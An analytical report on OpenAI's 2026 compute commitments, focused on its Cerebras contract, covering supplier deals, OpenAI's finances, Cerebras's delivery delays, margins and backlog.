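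OpenAI should by now have better evidence, such as how much Pro subscribers used Codex before and after they got Codex-Spark, or how the companies in the August preview changed their orders. It has published neither. Its announcement of the preview instead quotes satisfied customers, including John Crepezzi of the trading firm Jane Street, who said the speed "enables different ways of using the models". OpenAI also says its own researchers are moving from overnight experiments towards several rounds in a working day. These accounts are believable, but they can't show what an average user would do, because OpenAI picked customers whose work suited a fast model and also picked the quotations.

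OpenAI's autumn prices allow a fairer test of whether customers will pay for speed. GPT-6.1 Sol normally costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and its Ultrafast mode costs six times as much for up to eight times the speed. If customers keep paying that premium, it will be evidence of demand for speed, but not for Cerebras chips, because Ultrafast runs on Nvidia's. OpenAI hasn't released sales figures for Ultrafast.

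Subscriptions to Pro 500 would be harder to interpret, because the plan also includes the largest usage allowance and some people will buy it for that alone. Subscribers' later use of Ultrafast is more informative. Ultrafast uses up the allowance faster, so they have to decide for each job whether the speed is worth having less left for other work.

When a programmer is actually waiting for the output, the premium is far less than the cost of the time saved. In the bug-fixing example, the 30,000 output tokens would cost $0.30 at the standard price and $1.80 with Ultrafast. If Ultrafast raised the speed from 50 to 400 tokens per second, it would save almost nine minutes. The extra charge for output would come to about $10 per hour of waiting avoided, and the input would also cost more.

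## Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers of computing power

OpenAI told investors in April 2026 that it planned to have 30 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030, according to *AI: Anthropic's $517B vs OpenAI's $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026). The 750 megawatts from Cerebras would be 2.5% of that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists Microsoft, Oracle and the GPU cloud company CoreWeave as the main sources of OpenAI's current capacity. Since the autumn of 2025, OpenAI has also made large commitments to at least six other companies, including Cerebras.

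### OpenAI's commitments in December 2026

| Supplier or site | Capacity | Stated value | Period | Hardware | Purpose | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 0.75 GW, option on 1.25 GW | More than $20 billion | Delivery 2026–2028 | Wafer-scale chips | Low-latency inference | Binding purchase, plus an option |
| Nvidia, 2025 plan | At least 10 GW | No purchase price | From second half of 2026 | Vera Rubin GPUs | Training and inference | Letter of intent |
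| SB Energy, Ohio | 8 GW | Not disclosed | First 0.8 GW in 2028; 20-year lease | Nvidia GPUs | Training and OpenAI's products | Signed, subject to permits and financing |
| AMD | 6 GW | Not disclosed | From second half of 2026 | Instinct GPUs | Training and inference | Signed; unclear how much is binding |
| TensorWave | 0.46 GW | Not disclosed | From 2027, for six years | AMD MI455X GPUs | Not stated | Signed; terms not public |
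| Broadcom | 10 GW | Not disclosed | Second half of 2026 to end of 2029 | OpenAI's own chip | Cheaper computing | Joint project; purchase terms not public |
| Oracle, Stargate sites | 6 GW | About $300 billion | About five years | Not specified | General | Signed; cancellation terms not public |
| Microsoft | Not disclosed | $250 billion | No timetable | Azure cloud | General | Signed; cancellation terms not public |
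| Amazon | Includes 2 GW of Trainium | $138 billion | Eight years | Trainium and other cloud services | General | Signed; cancellation terms not public |
| CoreWeave | Not disclosed | Up to $22.4 billion | Not stated | GPUs | General | Upper limit; partly cancellable |
| Georgia site | 3.2 GW | At least $20 billion | From 2028 | Not announced | Not stated | OpenAI's own building project |

The largest site is in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI (2026) announced in August that it would lease about 8 gigawatts there from SB Energy, a SoftBank company that will build, own and operate the data centre. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available. The buildings will house only Nvidia's AI hardware, though Nvidia's finance chief mentioned "limited exceptions" in remarks quoted by Jon Peddie Research.

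Hess (2026) reports in *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales* that Nvidia got this exclusivity in return for supporting the lease with its own credit. The deal is mostly a guarantee, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. If OpenAI abandons the lease, no other tenant is found and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia pays the difference in value, up to $105 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026) describes Nvidia as agreeing to spend as much as $105 billion, but Nvidia may never pay any of it. The guarantee covers the land, power and building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts, and SB Energy (2026) has given Nvidia an option on the other 3.75 gigawatts.

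AMD agreed in October 2025 to supply OpenAI with 6 gigawatts of GPUs, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026, according to Quartz's *Tracking OpenAI's flurry of deals with Nvidia, Walmart, AMD, and more*. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI also booked 457 megawatts of AMD chips from TensorWave, a small cloud company. TensorWave had 35 megawatts installed at the time and must grow thirteenfold by early 2028, based on figures in Nexithon Technologies' *TensorWave's 457 MW Is About 8% of the OpenAI-AMD Plan* (2026). Like Cerebras, TensorWave has an order from OpenAI far larger than anything it has run before.

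OpenAI is designing its own chip, Jalapeno, with Broadcom. They plan to deploy 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI's 26-GW Chip Commitments Boost Supplier Outlook, Expose Financing and Power Hurdles*. Broadcom expects to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in its 2027 fiscal year, according to 鲍 and 张's *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. That leaves most of the 10 gigawatts for the following two years or so. Broadcom has warned that land, power and buildings will determine the timing.

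Most of the money in OpenAI's computing deals with published values goes to three cloud companies. Oracle's $300 billion deal was originally for 4.5 gigawatts, according to CIO Dive. 鲍 and 张 put Oracle's total at 6 gigawatts, most of it still in development. Microsoft's $250 billion deal has no public timetable. CoreWeave's $22.4 billion is a maximum and doesn't guarantee the company any revenue, according to research by the firm Bernstein reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

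### What has changed since January

OpenAI has mostly added to its commitments during 2026. It enlarged the Amazon contract from $38 billion to $138 billion, signed the Ohio lease and decided to lead the design and financing of its own data centre in Georgia. In February it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reports that the forecast had reached $750 billion by July. A company presentation from the same month gave $856 billion, according to the Financial Times, as cited in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan cautions that the $856 billion may include infrastructure that the February figure left out.

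Nvidia's financial promises shrank over the same period. Its letter of intent to invest $100 billion in OpenAI became a $30 billion equity stake early in the year, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Nvidia also cut a planned $250 billion guarantee for the Ohio site before signing. It is unclear whether the 8 gigawatts in Ohio are part of the letter's 10 gigawatts or replace some of them.

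As of December 5, the Cerebras order was still 750 megawatts through 2028, according to *OpenAI Spending Worries Overshadow Cerebras* (Prior, 2026). OpenAI thus raised its overall spending plan by at least a quarter, apparently without using its option for extra Cerebras capacity. The option runs to the end of the decade, so this doesn't show what OpenAI thinks of the chips.

### Why the figures don't add up to a total

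The chip agreements with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom total 26 gigawatts, a sum that The Information published in October 2025. All the capacities in the table, excluding the Cerebras option, total about 46 gigawatts, more than one and a half times what OpenAI plans to have by 2030. Part of the excess arises because construction in Ohio continues until 2032. Much of the rest is probably double counting, since the chipmaker that sells the processors, the cloud company that rents out the computers and the landlord that owns the building may all report capacity for the same machines. The TensorWave contract is a possible example, because neither company has disclosed whether its 457 megawatts count towards AMD's 6 gigawatts.

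Figures in gigawatts can measure different things. OpenAI describes the Ohio site as 8 gigawatts of computing equipment, while Deutscher's headline gives 10 gigawatts, the amount of new energy infrastructure that will support it. Cerebras has not said which of these its 750 megawatts refers to.

Dollar totals have worse problems. In 2025 the investor Tunguz calculated that OpenAI had committed $1.15 trillion. His list includes $350 billion for Broadcom, which had disclosed no price, and $100 billion for Nvidia, which is the amount Nvidia planned to invest in OpenAI, not what OpenAI planned to pay for chips. The Georgia project's $20 billion presumably excludes chips, since it works out at about $6 billion per gigawatt, while OpenAI executives put the full cost of a gigawatt at around $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has now signed $1 trillion worth of AI infrastructure contracts*.

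A narrower and more useful tally, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts. This equals the sum of Oracle's $300 billion, Microsoft's $250 billion, Amazon's $138 billion, CoreWeave's $22.4 billion and Cerebras's $20 billion. All five are payments for the use of computers, so they overlap much less. AIStockWire leaves out data-centre leases because a tenant often resells the leased space as cloud computing.

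On that tally, Cerebras gets about 2.7% of the money and about 2.5% of the planned gigawatts. Its share of everything OpenAI will spend is lower, because the $730.4 billion excludes AMD, Broadcom and the Ohio site. Its share of the 30 gigawatts would rise to almost 7% if OpenAI used the whole option.

The contracts differ too much for the similar percentages to show that a Cerebras megawatt costs about the same as any other. If OpenAI pays Oracle $60 billion a year for 4.5 gigawatts, as Tunguz assumed, a megawatt costs $13.3 million a year, compared with $6.7 million to $8.9 million from Cerebras. But the Cerebras price excludes rent and electricity, which OpenAI pays separately and Oracle's price may well include. A megawatt from each supplier also delivers a different amount of computing.

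### Does OpenAI match systems to workloads?

In the January announcement, Sachin Katti of OpenAI described the company's strategy as building "a resilient portfolio that matches the right systems to the right workloads". Any second supplier makes OpenAI more resilient, because the company can carry on if one supplier fails or raises its prices. Matching systems to workloads means using each kind of machine for the job it does best, which only makes sense if the machines differ.

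Cerebras fits the second idea better than any other supplier in the table. OpenAI bought Cerebras's wafers to generate text quickly for a few users, which they do well, but they are poor value for most other work. Jalapeno also fits if OpenAI can make computing cheaper by designing a chip around its own models. Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs do largely the same jobs as each other, and the cloud contracts are for computing in general.

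Without Jalapeno, only the Cerebras order clearly fits the description, and it is one-fortieth of the capacity OpenAI plans to have by 2030. The slogan fairly describes why OpenAI bought from Cerebras, but not how it chose most of its suppliers. OpenAI also ran its later Ultrafast modes on Nvidia's GPUs, which does not fit the slogan neatly.

### Bargaining power over Nvidia

The Cerebras order put pressure on Nvidia, at most, in the market for fast inference. Quartz credits the AMD agreement with giving OpenAI leverage in talks with Nvidia, since a customer that can credibly take its business elsewhere can ask for lower prices or earlier delivery. That argument is weaker for Cerebras, because the order's 750 megawatts are less than a tenth of what Nvidia is to equip in Ohio alone, and OpenAI can't threaten to train its models on machines it bought for fast inference.

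The Ohio deal is the best evidence of how strong OpenAI's bargaining position was by August. OpenAI got a guarantee that made the lease possible, in return for largely excluding Nvidia's competitors from the site for 20 years. A customer in a strong position would not normally agree to that, although OpenAI gave up little if it planned to fill the site with Nvidia hardware anyway. The prices OpenAI pays for GPUs would settle the question, but neither company publishes them.

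### Scarce chips, memory and power

The shortage of computing power continued after January. According to 鲍 and 张, an unnamed person familiar with OpenAI's figures told The New York Times in September that the company was still very short of it. They also quote Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that supply met only about 70% of demand.

The shortage gives OpenAI a reason to buy from Cerebras in particular. 鲍 and 张 list high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which GPUs need, among the bottlenecks. Cerebras builds its memory into the wafer, so it can add capacity without competing for HBM. It still needs silicon wafers, electricity and buildings, which are also scarce, but a buyer worried about memory supplies would value a supplier that doesn't need HBM, even if its chips were no faster.

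Cerebras was to start delivering in 2026, two years before the first capacity in Ohio. A shortage of computing power is therefore a stronger alternative to the speed explanation than bargaining power is, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI advertised the purchase as low-latency capacity.

### Shares in suppliers

AMD's warrant most closely resembles the one Cerebras gave OpenAI. Both let OpenAI buy shares for almost nothing as it buys computing power.

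| | AMD | Cerebras |
|---|---|---|
| Shares OpenAI can buy | Up to 160 million | Up to 33.4 million |
| Price per share | 1 cent | Less than 1 cent |
| Part of the company | About 10% | About 13% |
| Computing covered | 6 GW | 2 GW, including the option |
| Other conditions | AMD's share price must reach set levels, the highest being $600 | OpenAI's loan; a $40 billion market value or certain fee payments |
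| Value at the share price when granted | About $32 billion | $2.7 billion |
| Value per megawatt | $5.3 million | $1.4 million |

AMD offered OpenAI almost four times as much in shares per megawatt as Cerebras did. This comparison overstates AMD's offer, because AMD's share price was about $200 at the time and the last shares vest only if the price triples. But if that happens and OpenAI meets the other conditions, the shares will be worth $96 billion. Tunguz estimated the whole AMD purchase at $90 billion, so the shares could in principle cover the full price of the chips, at the expense of AMD's other shareholders. The Cerebras warrant would cover the price of the computing only if Cerebras's shares rose to several times their offering price.

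The hope of profiting from a supplier's shares could therefore have influenced OpenAI's AMD order much more than its Cerebras order. It explains little of OpenAI's buying as a whole. The contracts with Oracle and Microsoft, by far the largest, show no sign of a similar warrant, and Nvidia itself bought shares in OpenAI.

### The cost of using five kinds of chip

OpenAI is committed to Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, Amazon's Trainium, Jalapeno and Cerebras's wafers. To run a model on all of them, engineers have to write and tune the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on each chip, divide the model among machines to suit their memory, and check that the answers stay the same. They have to repeat some of this work for every new model. C# Corner, a website for programmers, pointed out in 2025 that even with two GPU suppliers, OpenAI would need software that can move work between them without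 losing performance.

Inefficient software can waste most of a machine's computing capacity. In research by He and colleagues on eight Cerebras wafers, newer software produced 56 times as many tokens as an earlier version would have on the same hardware. Under its take-or-pay contract with Cerebras, OpenAI pays for any capacity wasted this way.

The cost of supporting a kind of chip is roughly the same for a small order as for a large one. If it takes 300 engineers, each costing $1.5 million a year including the computers they use for testing, the total is $450 million a year. Spread over 750 megawatts, that is $600,000 per megawatt, or 7% to 9% of what OpenAI pays Cerebras. Spread over AMD's 6 gigawatts, it is $75,000 per megawatt. The real numbers may be quite different, but a small order for an unusual chip has to offer something that a slightly larger GPU order would not.

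Using different kinds of chips also makes capacity harder to share. OpenAI can't switch idle wafers to other work as it can with GPUs, so each group of machines needs its own reserve for busy periods. A system that reads prompts on Nvidia's GPUs and writes answers on Cerebras's wafers works best with the two close together, but the exclusivity in Ohio may prevent OpenAI from installing the wafers at its largest GPU site.

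AI is probably reducing the labor this work requires. OpenAI used its own models to improve the inference software for Ultrafast on Nvidia's GPUs, and those models could do the same for other chips. That would make it easier for OpenAI to add or drop a supplier like Cerebras.

### Whether OpenAI can pay

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, The Next Web reported in November. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. At the end of November, its annualised revenue (revenue from a recent period, often a month, extended to a full year) was about $50 billion, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026).

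The two revenue figures are consistent. 财联社's *OpenAI，营收不及预期* (2026) reports that annualised revenue rose 77% in the third quarter, to about $50 billion, so it must have been about $28 billion at the start of the quarter. Averaging the two gives $39 billion a year, or just under $10 billion a quarter. Reports in September put annualised revenue at $70 billion, but people familiar with the matter told 财联社 that investors had adjusted that figure to match Anthropic's accounting, which includes sales through cloud partners.

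OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, more than it had planned. A source told Forlini that OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash or easy to sell, the money would last almost three years at the current rate. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, and in early October its finance chief, Sarah Friar, still called the company very well capitalised.

According to Stan, OpenAI's July presentation forecasts that revenue will rise from about $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, which is growth of about 77% a year for four years. Even with that growth, OpenAI would use up $278 billion of cash from 2026 to 2030. After subtracting this year's $45 billion and the $130 billion in hand, it would still have to raise roughly $100 billion, which is less than it has raised in a single round.

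But the margin for error is small. Assuming steady growth along that path, a 20% shortfall every year from 2027 would reduce OpenAI's total revenue by about $145 billion by 2030. Without spending cuts, it would have to raise about $250 billion instead of $100 billion.

Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler, quoted by 杨, estimates that OpenAI's known contracts will cost $614 billion through 2030 if all of them go to plan, with a peak of $184 billion in 2031. He expects delays and cancellations to reduce or postpone some of this spending, since suppliers usually charge only once capacity is running. Cancelling may be difficult, though. AIStockWire found no public cancellation terms for $688 billion of the contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI could cancel them.

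Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank DA Davidson, already doubted OpenAI's finances in 2025, when he said the company was "in no position to make any of these commitments", according to The Decoder. Investors have since supplied far more money than OpenAI had then. But Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio suggests that some of OpenAI's partners share Luria's concern, since SB Energy would have had less need for the guarantee if it had been willing to rely on OpenAI's signature alone.

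### The worries of early December

On December 3 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal target. The Journal attributed this partly to the poor reception of the GPT-6.2 models. Forlini adds that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, although it had already lowered the amount and the valuation it sought. In October it had been discussing a round of about $30 billion.

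Shares in OpenAI's suppliers fell the next day. CoreWeave lost 12% and Oracle more than 9%, while Cerebras lost almost 18% and closed at $105.36. Nvidia fell 8%, but Huang had also just testified at a difficult Senate hearing. The fall in Cerebras shares also hurt OpenAI. The 10 million shares it took in July were worth $1.86 billion at the offering price and about $1.06 billion at the December 4 close. They are a poor reserve for hard times because bad news about OpenAI lowers their value.

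OpenAI answered that it was "rapidly growing" into an "increasingly diversified business". It told Forlini that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter and that advertising was growing fast. This doesn't contradict the Journal's report, because the third quarter ended in September and the stagnation came in October and November. But two flat months are too few to show that growth has ended, especially after the company had grown by 77% in the previous three months.

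Taken alone, the Cerebras contract is affordable. With all 750 megawatts running, the fees, excluding rent and electricity, would be $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year, or 10% to 13% of OpenAI's current annualised revenue. Cancelling the contract would save far less than postponing part of the Oracle contract, and OpenAI can't simply end it while Cerebras delivers on time.

Cerebras is more at risk than its small share of OpenAI's spending suggests. Moerdler thinks the big cloud companies face limited near-term risk, and that specialised suppliers would suffer more once computing power is no longer scarce, because they depend on expensive financing and steady rental demand. If OpenAI has to cut spending, the easiest part of the Cerebras deal to give up is the option on another 1.25 gigawatts, which it can let lapse without paying anything.

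## Delivery so far and Cerebras's accounts

Cerebras is late delivering the first computing capacity it owes OpenAI. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, blamed delays in contracts for data-centre space, Sina Finance (2026) reported on November 13. Eastmoney's *Cerebras联席CEO表示：与行业其他公司一样 其数据中心建设也出现了延迟* (2026) adds that construction was also late, as it was for the rest of the industry. Neither report gives the length of the delay. Cerebras has not published the contract's delivery dates or the number of megawatts running for OpenAI, but its accounts allow an estimate.

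### How much of the first 250 megawatts is running

OpenAI has been paying for its computing by deducting the bills from the money it lent Cerebras in January. The loan balance fell from $982.9 million at the end of March to $918.2 million at the end of June, according to Cerebras's second-quarter accounts. The cash flow statement shows no cash repayment, so OpenAI must have deducted about $65 million of bills, three times as much as in the first quarter.

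At $20 billion for 750 megawatts, OpenAI pays $6.7 million to $8.9 million per megawatt per year. If it deducted all its bills, as it seems to have done in the first quarter, $65 million would pay for 29 to 39 megawatts for three months. The bills may also include the $14.5 million of rent, power and similar costs that Cerebras passed on to customers that quarter, which would leave enough for only 23 to 30 megawatts.

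Cerebras reports "core" revenue, its own measure, which excludes the passed-on costs and is not reduced for shares given to customers. Core cloud revenue rose from $127.7 million in the second quarter to about $145 million in the third. If we also assume that other cloud customers spent as much as before, OpenAI's part was $67 million to $82 million, enough for 30 to 50 megawatts, or at most a fifth of the first 250.

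Cerebras's spending on equipment leads to a similar estimate. SemiAnalysis estimated that the parts for one CS-3 and its memory server cost $450,000. Forty of these systems draw about a megawatt, so the parts for each megawatt cost about $18 million. Cerebras spent $549 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, enough for about 30 megawatts of systems if it had bought nothing else. The $987 million of property and equipment on its books at the end of June would correspond to about 55 megawatts.

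These estimates could be too low, because the first tranches may be cheaper than the average, OpenAI may have taken some capacity as hardware, and machines switched on late in a quarter add little to that quarter's revenue. But the estimates are far below 250 megawatts. Cerebras forecasts fourth-quarter core revenue of $310 million to $330 million, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Even if OpenAI accounted for the whole increase over the third quarter, it would be paying for an average of about 110 megawatts. Cerebras would have to switch on more capacity in the last weeks of December than in the rest of the year to reach 250 megawatts by January.

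Cerebras may have expected slow delivery well before November. In its June accounts, it expected to settle only $736 million of OpenAI's $918 million loan within a year. If 250 megawatts were running from January 2027, OpenAI's bills would be enough to settle the whole loan by that June. This is weak evidence, since OpenAI may not plan to deduct every bill in full from the loan.

### Buildings and power

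A shortage of data-centre space had already squeezed margins in Cerebras's June results, and the shares fell 10% (Dina, 2026). Cerebras's finance chief, Bob Komin, told analysts that the company was leasing back capacity it had previously installed with an existing client so that it could serve customers sooner (Quartz, 2026).

By August, Cerebras had more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity either live or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. That figure covers all of its customers, and the company didn't say how much of it was live. OpenAI alone is to receive 750 megawatts by the end of 2028. A signed lease doesn't guarantee that a building will have power and cooling on time, as the November delay shows.

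Cerebras announced one of its largest sites on September 1. Insider Monkey's *Cerebras (CBRS) Plants A 165 MW Flag In Finland* describes a 165-megawatt site in Mikkeli, Finland, with Compute Nordic Finland as the partner. That capacity would be more than a fifth of OpenAI's order, but it is unclear whether OpenAI will use the site.

Distance from users matters little when an agent writes text for several minutes, because a signal takes around a tenth of a second to travel from Finland to the eastern United States and back. The delay would add up for an agent that exchanges hundreds of short messages with a programmer's computer.

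### Wafers and assembly

At 40 systems per megawatt, 750 megawatts require about 30,000 wafers, or roughly 830 a month over three years. That is a small order for TSMC, whose large factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month. In August Cerebras said it had secured the TSMC wafers "needed for continued growth", but did not give a quantity or the length of any agreement. Three months earlier, it had warned in its prospectus that its suppliers generally make no long-term commitments, so it is unclear how firm the new arrangement is.

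Cerebras doesn't need HBM, and it also avoids two other shortages that limit GPU production, in TSMC's newer 3-nanometre manufacturing and in CoWoS, the packaging process that joins a GPU to its memory. This makes it more likely that buildings rather than chips are delaying OpenAI's capacity.

Cerebras has to expand assembly much faster than it ever has. The company has added production lines at three contract manufacturers, Flex, Sanmina and Rocket EMS, and planned to increase manufacturing capacity more than tenfold in 2026. However, it has not published how many systems it actually builds.

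Using the newer CS-4 could cut the number of wafers needed by about half. OpenAI's contract is for a number of megawatts, and each CS-4 wafer draws about twice as much power as a CS-3 wafer, so 15,000 wafers would be enough if every machine were a CS-4. OpenAI would have to accept the newer system on those terms, but it might do so gladly, since each wafer is also about twice as fast.

### Paying for the machines

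At the end of June, Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, including $685 million of restricted cash. It also had an $850 million bank credit line. On the estimate above, the parts for 750 megawatts of CS-3 systems would cost about $13.5 billion, not counting assembly, staff or machines for other customers.

Cerebras doesn't need the whole sum at once, because OpenAI starts paying fees as each tranche arrives. But the fees for a megawatt, $6.7 million to $8.9 million a year, take two to almost three years to cover its $18 million of parts. The faster Cerebras delivers, the more cash it needs in the meantime. OpenAI's deductions slightly increase that need for now, because they are for money Cerebras already received in January.

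In November, Feldman said the company was evaluating its financing options, Wheatley reported. Selling shares has become less attractive since then. Raising $1 billion would have taken 5.4 million shares at the offering price of $185, compared with 9.5 million at the December 4 close of $105.36. Lenders may be a better source, especially with OpenAI's orders backing the loan, but the share price fell because of doubts about OpenAI's spending, which lenders may share.

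### Sales and losses since 2024

Cerebras was already growing quickly before OpenAI became a customer. Its revenue rose 76% in 2025, to $510.0 million, but it made an operating loss of $145.9 million. It still reported a net profit because a liability for a forward contract (an agreement to complete a transaction at a later date) was removed from its books, producing a non-cash gain of $363.3 million.

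Claw Times reports a 2025 net profit of $87.9 million. This seems too low, because the gain exceeded the operating loss by $217 million. The figure is probably the part of the profit that accounting rules assign to common shareholders. In the first half of 2025, Cerebras reported a net profit of $285.6 million but assigned only $110.6 million to common shareholders.

The table shows the first three quarters of 2026, with money in millions of dollars. The third-quarter losses are approximate.

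| | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue under accounting rules | 193.4 | 180.1 | 210.8 |
| Core revenue | 191.3 | 209.9 | 230.9 |
| Core hardware revenue | 111.6 | 82.1 | 86 |
| Core cloud revenue | 79.8 | 127.7 | 145 |
| Gross margin under accounting rules | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Operating loss | 15.0 | 477.2 | 224 |
| Net loss | 14.0 | 450.5 | 155 |

The first-quarter margin and losses come from The Energy Mag. The third-quarter operating and net losses are calculated from Yicai's figures of $266.2 million in operating expenses and a loss of 67 cents a share.

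The cloud business has grown every quarter. In August, Komin attributed most of the growth in core revenue to it, citing OpenAI's expanding deployment and greater use by other customers. Yang (2026), in *Cerebras电话会：“快速推理需求是无限的”，明年一季度上线AWS Bedrock*, reports that the shares still fell about 17% after hours that day, and that hardware revenue was down 23% from a year earlier. Core hardware revenue, which leaves out the deduction for customers' shares, rose 17%.

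Most of the second-quarter loss came from paying employees in shares, which cost $377 million, up from less than $10 million in the first quarter. The increase was presumably because the stock-market listing in May triggered awards that staff had earned over several years. The third-quarter loss also includes pay in shares, but it is a better guide to the current business.

Reuters' *Cerebras shares surge as profit surprise, forecast raise ease AI spending worries* (2026) describes a surprise profit in that quarter, while Wheatley writes that Cerebras has yet to show one. Both can be right. Cerebras had an adjusted operating loss of about $32 million, a margin of -14%. But the gap between its operating loss and net loss implies roughly $70 million of other income, probably interest on the money from the share offering. Adding that income would turn the adjusted loss into a profit of almost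 $40 million. On this reading, the profit came from interest on Cerebras's savings, and the company will lose that income as it spends the savings on machines.

Cerebras raised its forecast for the year twice. In August it expected core revenue of $880 million to $890 million. The fourth-quarter forecast it gave in November implies $942 million to $962 million, so sales exceeded the company's plan despite a delay to OpenAI's capacity. Some of the extra revenue may come from hardware, where Feldman sees an opportunity because GPU buyers face long waits.

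### Why gross margin fell

Gross margin is the percentage of revenue left after the direct costs of building and running the machines. Cerebras warned in June that its core gross margin would fall from 46.5% in the first quarter to between 36% and 38% in the second. It fell less than that, to 40.6%.

The leased-back capacity explains most of that fall. Cerebras pays a client to use machines it once sold, so it earns less from them than from machines it owns. Komin expected this to reduce the cloud business's core margin by 10 to 15 percentage points for the rest of 2026. That margin fell 11 points, from 53% in the first quarter to 42% in the second, while the hardware margin fell only three points.

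Under accounting rules the fall was much steeper, from 45% to 14%. Cerebras's reconciliation for the second quarter makes it possible to remove the main items one at a time:

| Second-quarter revenue and costs | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Under accounting rules | 14.2% |
| Leaving out passed-on data-centre costs | 15.2% |
| Also ignoring the deduction for customers' shares | 33.1% |
| Also leaving out employees' pay in shares and the related payroll tax | 40.6% |

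The shares given to customers had by far the largest effect. Cerebras subtracted $44.3 million from revenue for them (a contra-revenue charge), and because its costs stayed the same, gross profit fell by the full amount. This matters to investors because a company that can sell only at a discount has a lower margin than it would at list prices.

Passed-on costs had little effect on gross margin because there was so little OpenAI capacity. They will matter more as Cerebras opens sites. Suppose it sells $100 of computing and makes a gross profit of $40. If it also bills the customer for $25 of rent and electricity at cost, revenue rises to $125 and profit stays at $40. The margin falls from 40% to 32%, although the business is no worse off.

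Yicai reports a gross margin of 20% for the third quarter, against analysts' expectation of 35.7%. The analysts were probably forecasting something closer to the core margin, so the two figures may not be directly comparable. Adding back the $36.4 million deduction for customers' shares and leaving out passed-on costs raises the margin to about 34%, even before removing employees' pay in shares.

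Cerebras wants a core gross margin of at least 60% in the long run. If OpenAI's contract is worth $20 billion, it doesn't seem to allow that with CS-3 systems. A megawatt brings in about $26.7 million over the life of a tranche and needs about $18 million of parts, which leaves about a third of the revenue for everything else. The parts figure is an outside estimate and could be far off. The margin could be much higher if OpenAI extended the tranches to five years, if parts became cheaper, or if the CS-4 halved the number of wafers needed without doubling the cost of each.

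### When the backlog becomes revenue

Cerebras's remaining performance obligations, or backlog, rose from $24.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $25.4 billion in June 2026 and about $26 billion in September. Cerebras was delivering computing throughout, so its new orders must have exceeded the increase in backlog. They totaled up to about $1.2 billion in the first half of 2026.

New cloud contracts explain some of this. Yang reports that Cerebras signed six deals worth more than $30 million in the second quarter. Its new agreements included ones with Cognition and Lovable, which make coding tools. The June total excluded Amazon and other large cloud companies. Feldman said Cerebras signed its Microsoft contract about a month before the November results, after the quarter had ended. The small rise to $26 billion therefore doesn't show that Microsoft's deal is small, although Wheatley treats it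 as a sign that the recent deals, including Microsoft's, are small.

At the end of 2025, Cerebras expected to recognise only 15% of its backlog as revenue in 2026 and 2027, according to Claw Times, citing CNBC. The 15% must cover both years together, about $3.7 billion, since Cerebras expects less than $1 billion of core revenue in 2026. The other $20.9 billion would arrive in 2028 or later, when most of OpenAI's machines are supposed to be running.

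The company's newer plan fits that schedule. In August, Komin said revenue would more than triple in 2027. From about $950 million in 2026, revenue would rise to at least $2.85 billion in 2027, for a total of at least $3.8 billion over the two years. But this total includes customers who signed after 2025, so it leaves little room for further delays to OpenAI's capacity.

A delay normally only postpones this revenue, because each tranche's term runs from delivery. If the first 250 megawatts came six months late, Cerebras would wait that much longer for $830 million to $1.1 billion of fees. It would lose the money if OpenAI used its right to terminate over late delivery.

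The backlog could also shrink if OpenAI ran short of money or Cerebras could not finance the machines. Feldman's November remarks about financing and delays therefore matter more for the $26 billion than the quarter's new orders do. Contracted sales show that customers want the computing, but Cerebras may not have a building to house it.

### From Abu Dhabi to OpenAI

Before the OpenAI contract, Cerebras got most of its revenue from two related customers in Abu Dhabi. G42 accounted for 85% of revenue in 2024, and G42 and Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) together accounted for 86% in 2025. Cerebras could name more customers in 2025 than in 2024, but its dependence on the same group had not fallen much.

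OpenAI's share of Cerebras's revenue was small at first and then rose quickly. Cerebras recorded $16.9 million from OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, or 9% of the total. In the second quarter, the loan deductions suggest $50 million to $65 million of computing, roughly a quarter to a third of core revenue. OpenAI's share for the third quarter is about 30% to 35%, based on the estimates above. Revenue has become more evenly spread for now, partly because OpenAI's capacity is late.

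Cerebras's revenue will shift toward OpenAI once the capacity arrives. If 250 megawatts run for all of 2027, OpenAI will pay about $1.7 billion to $2.2 billion in fees that year. That would be 58% to 78% of $2.85 billion in revenue, comparable to MBZUAI's 62% share in 2025. OpenAI probably already accounts for most of the backlog, about 80% if its contract is valued at $20 billion.

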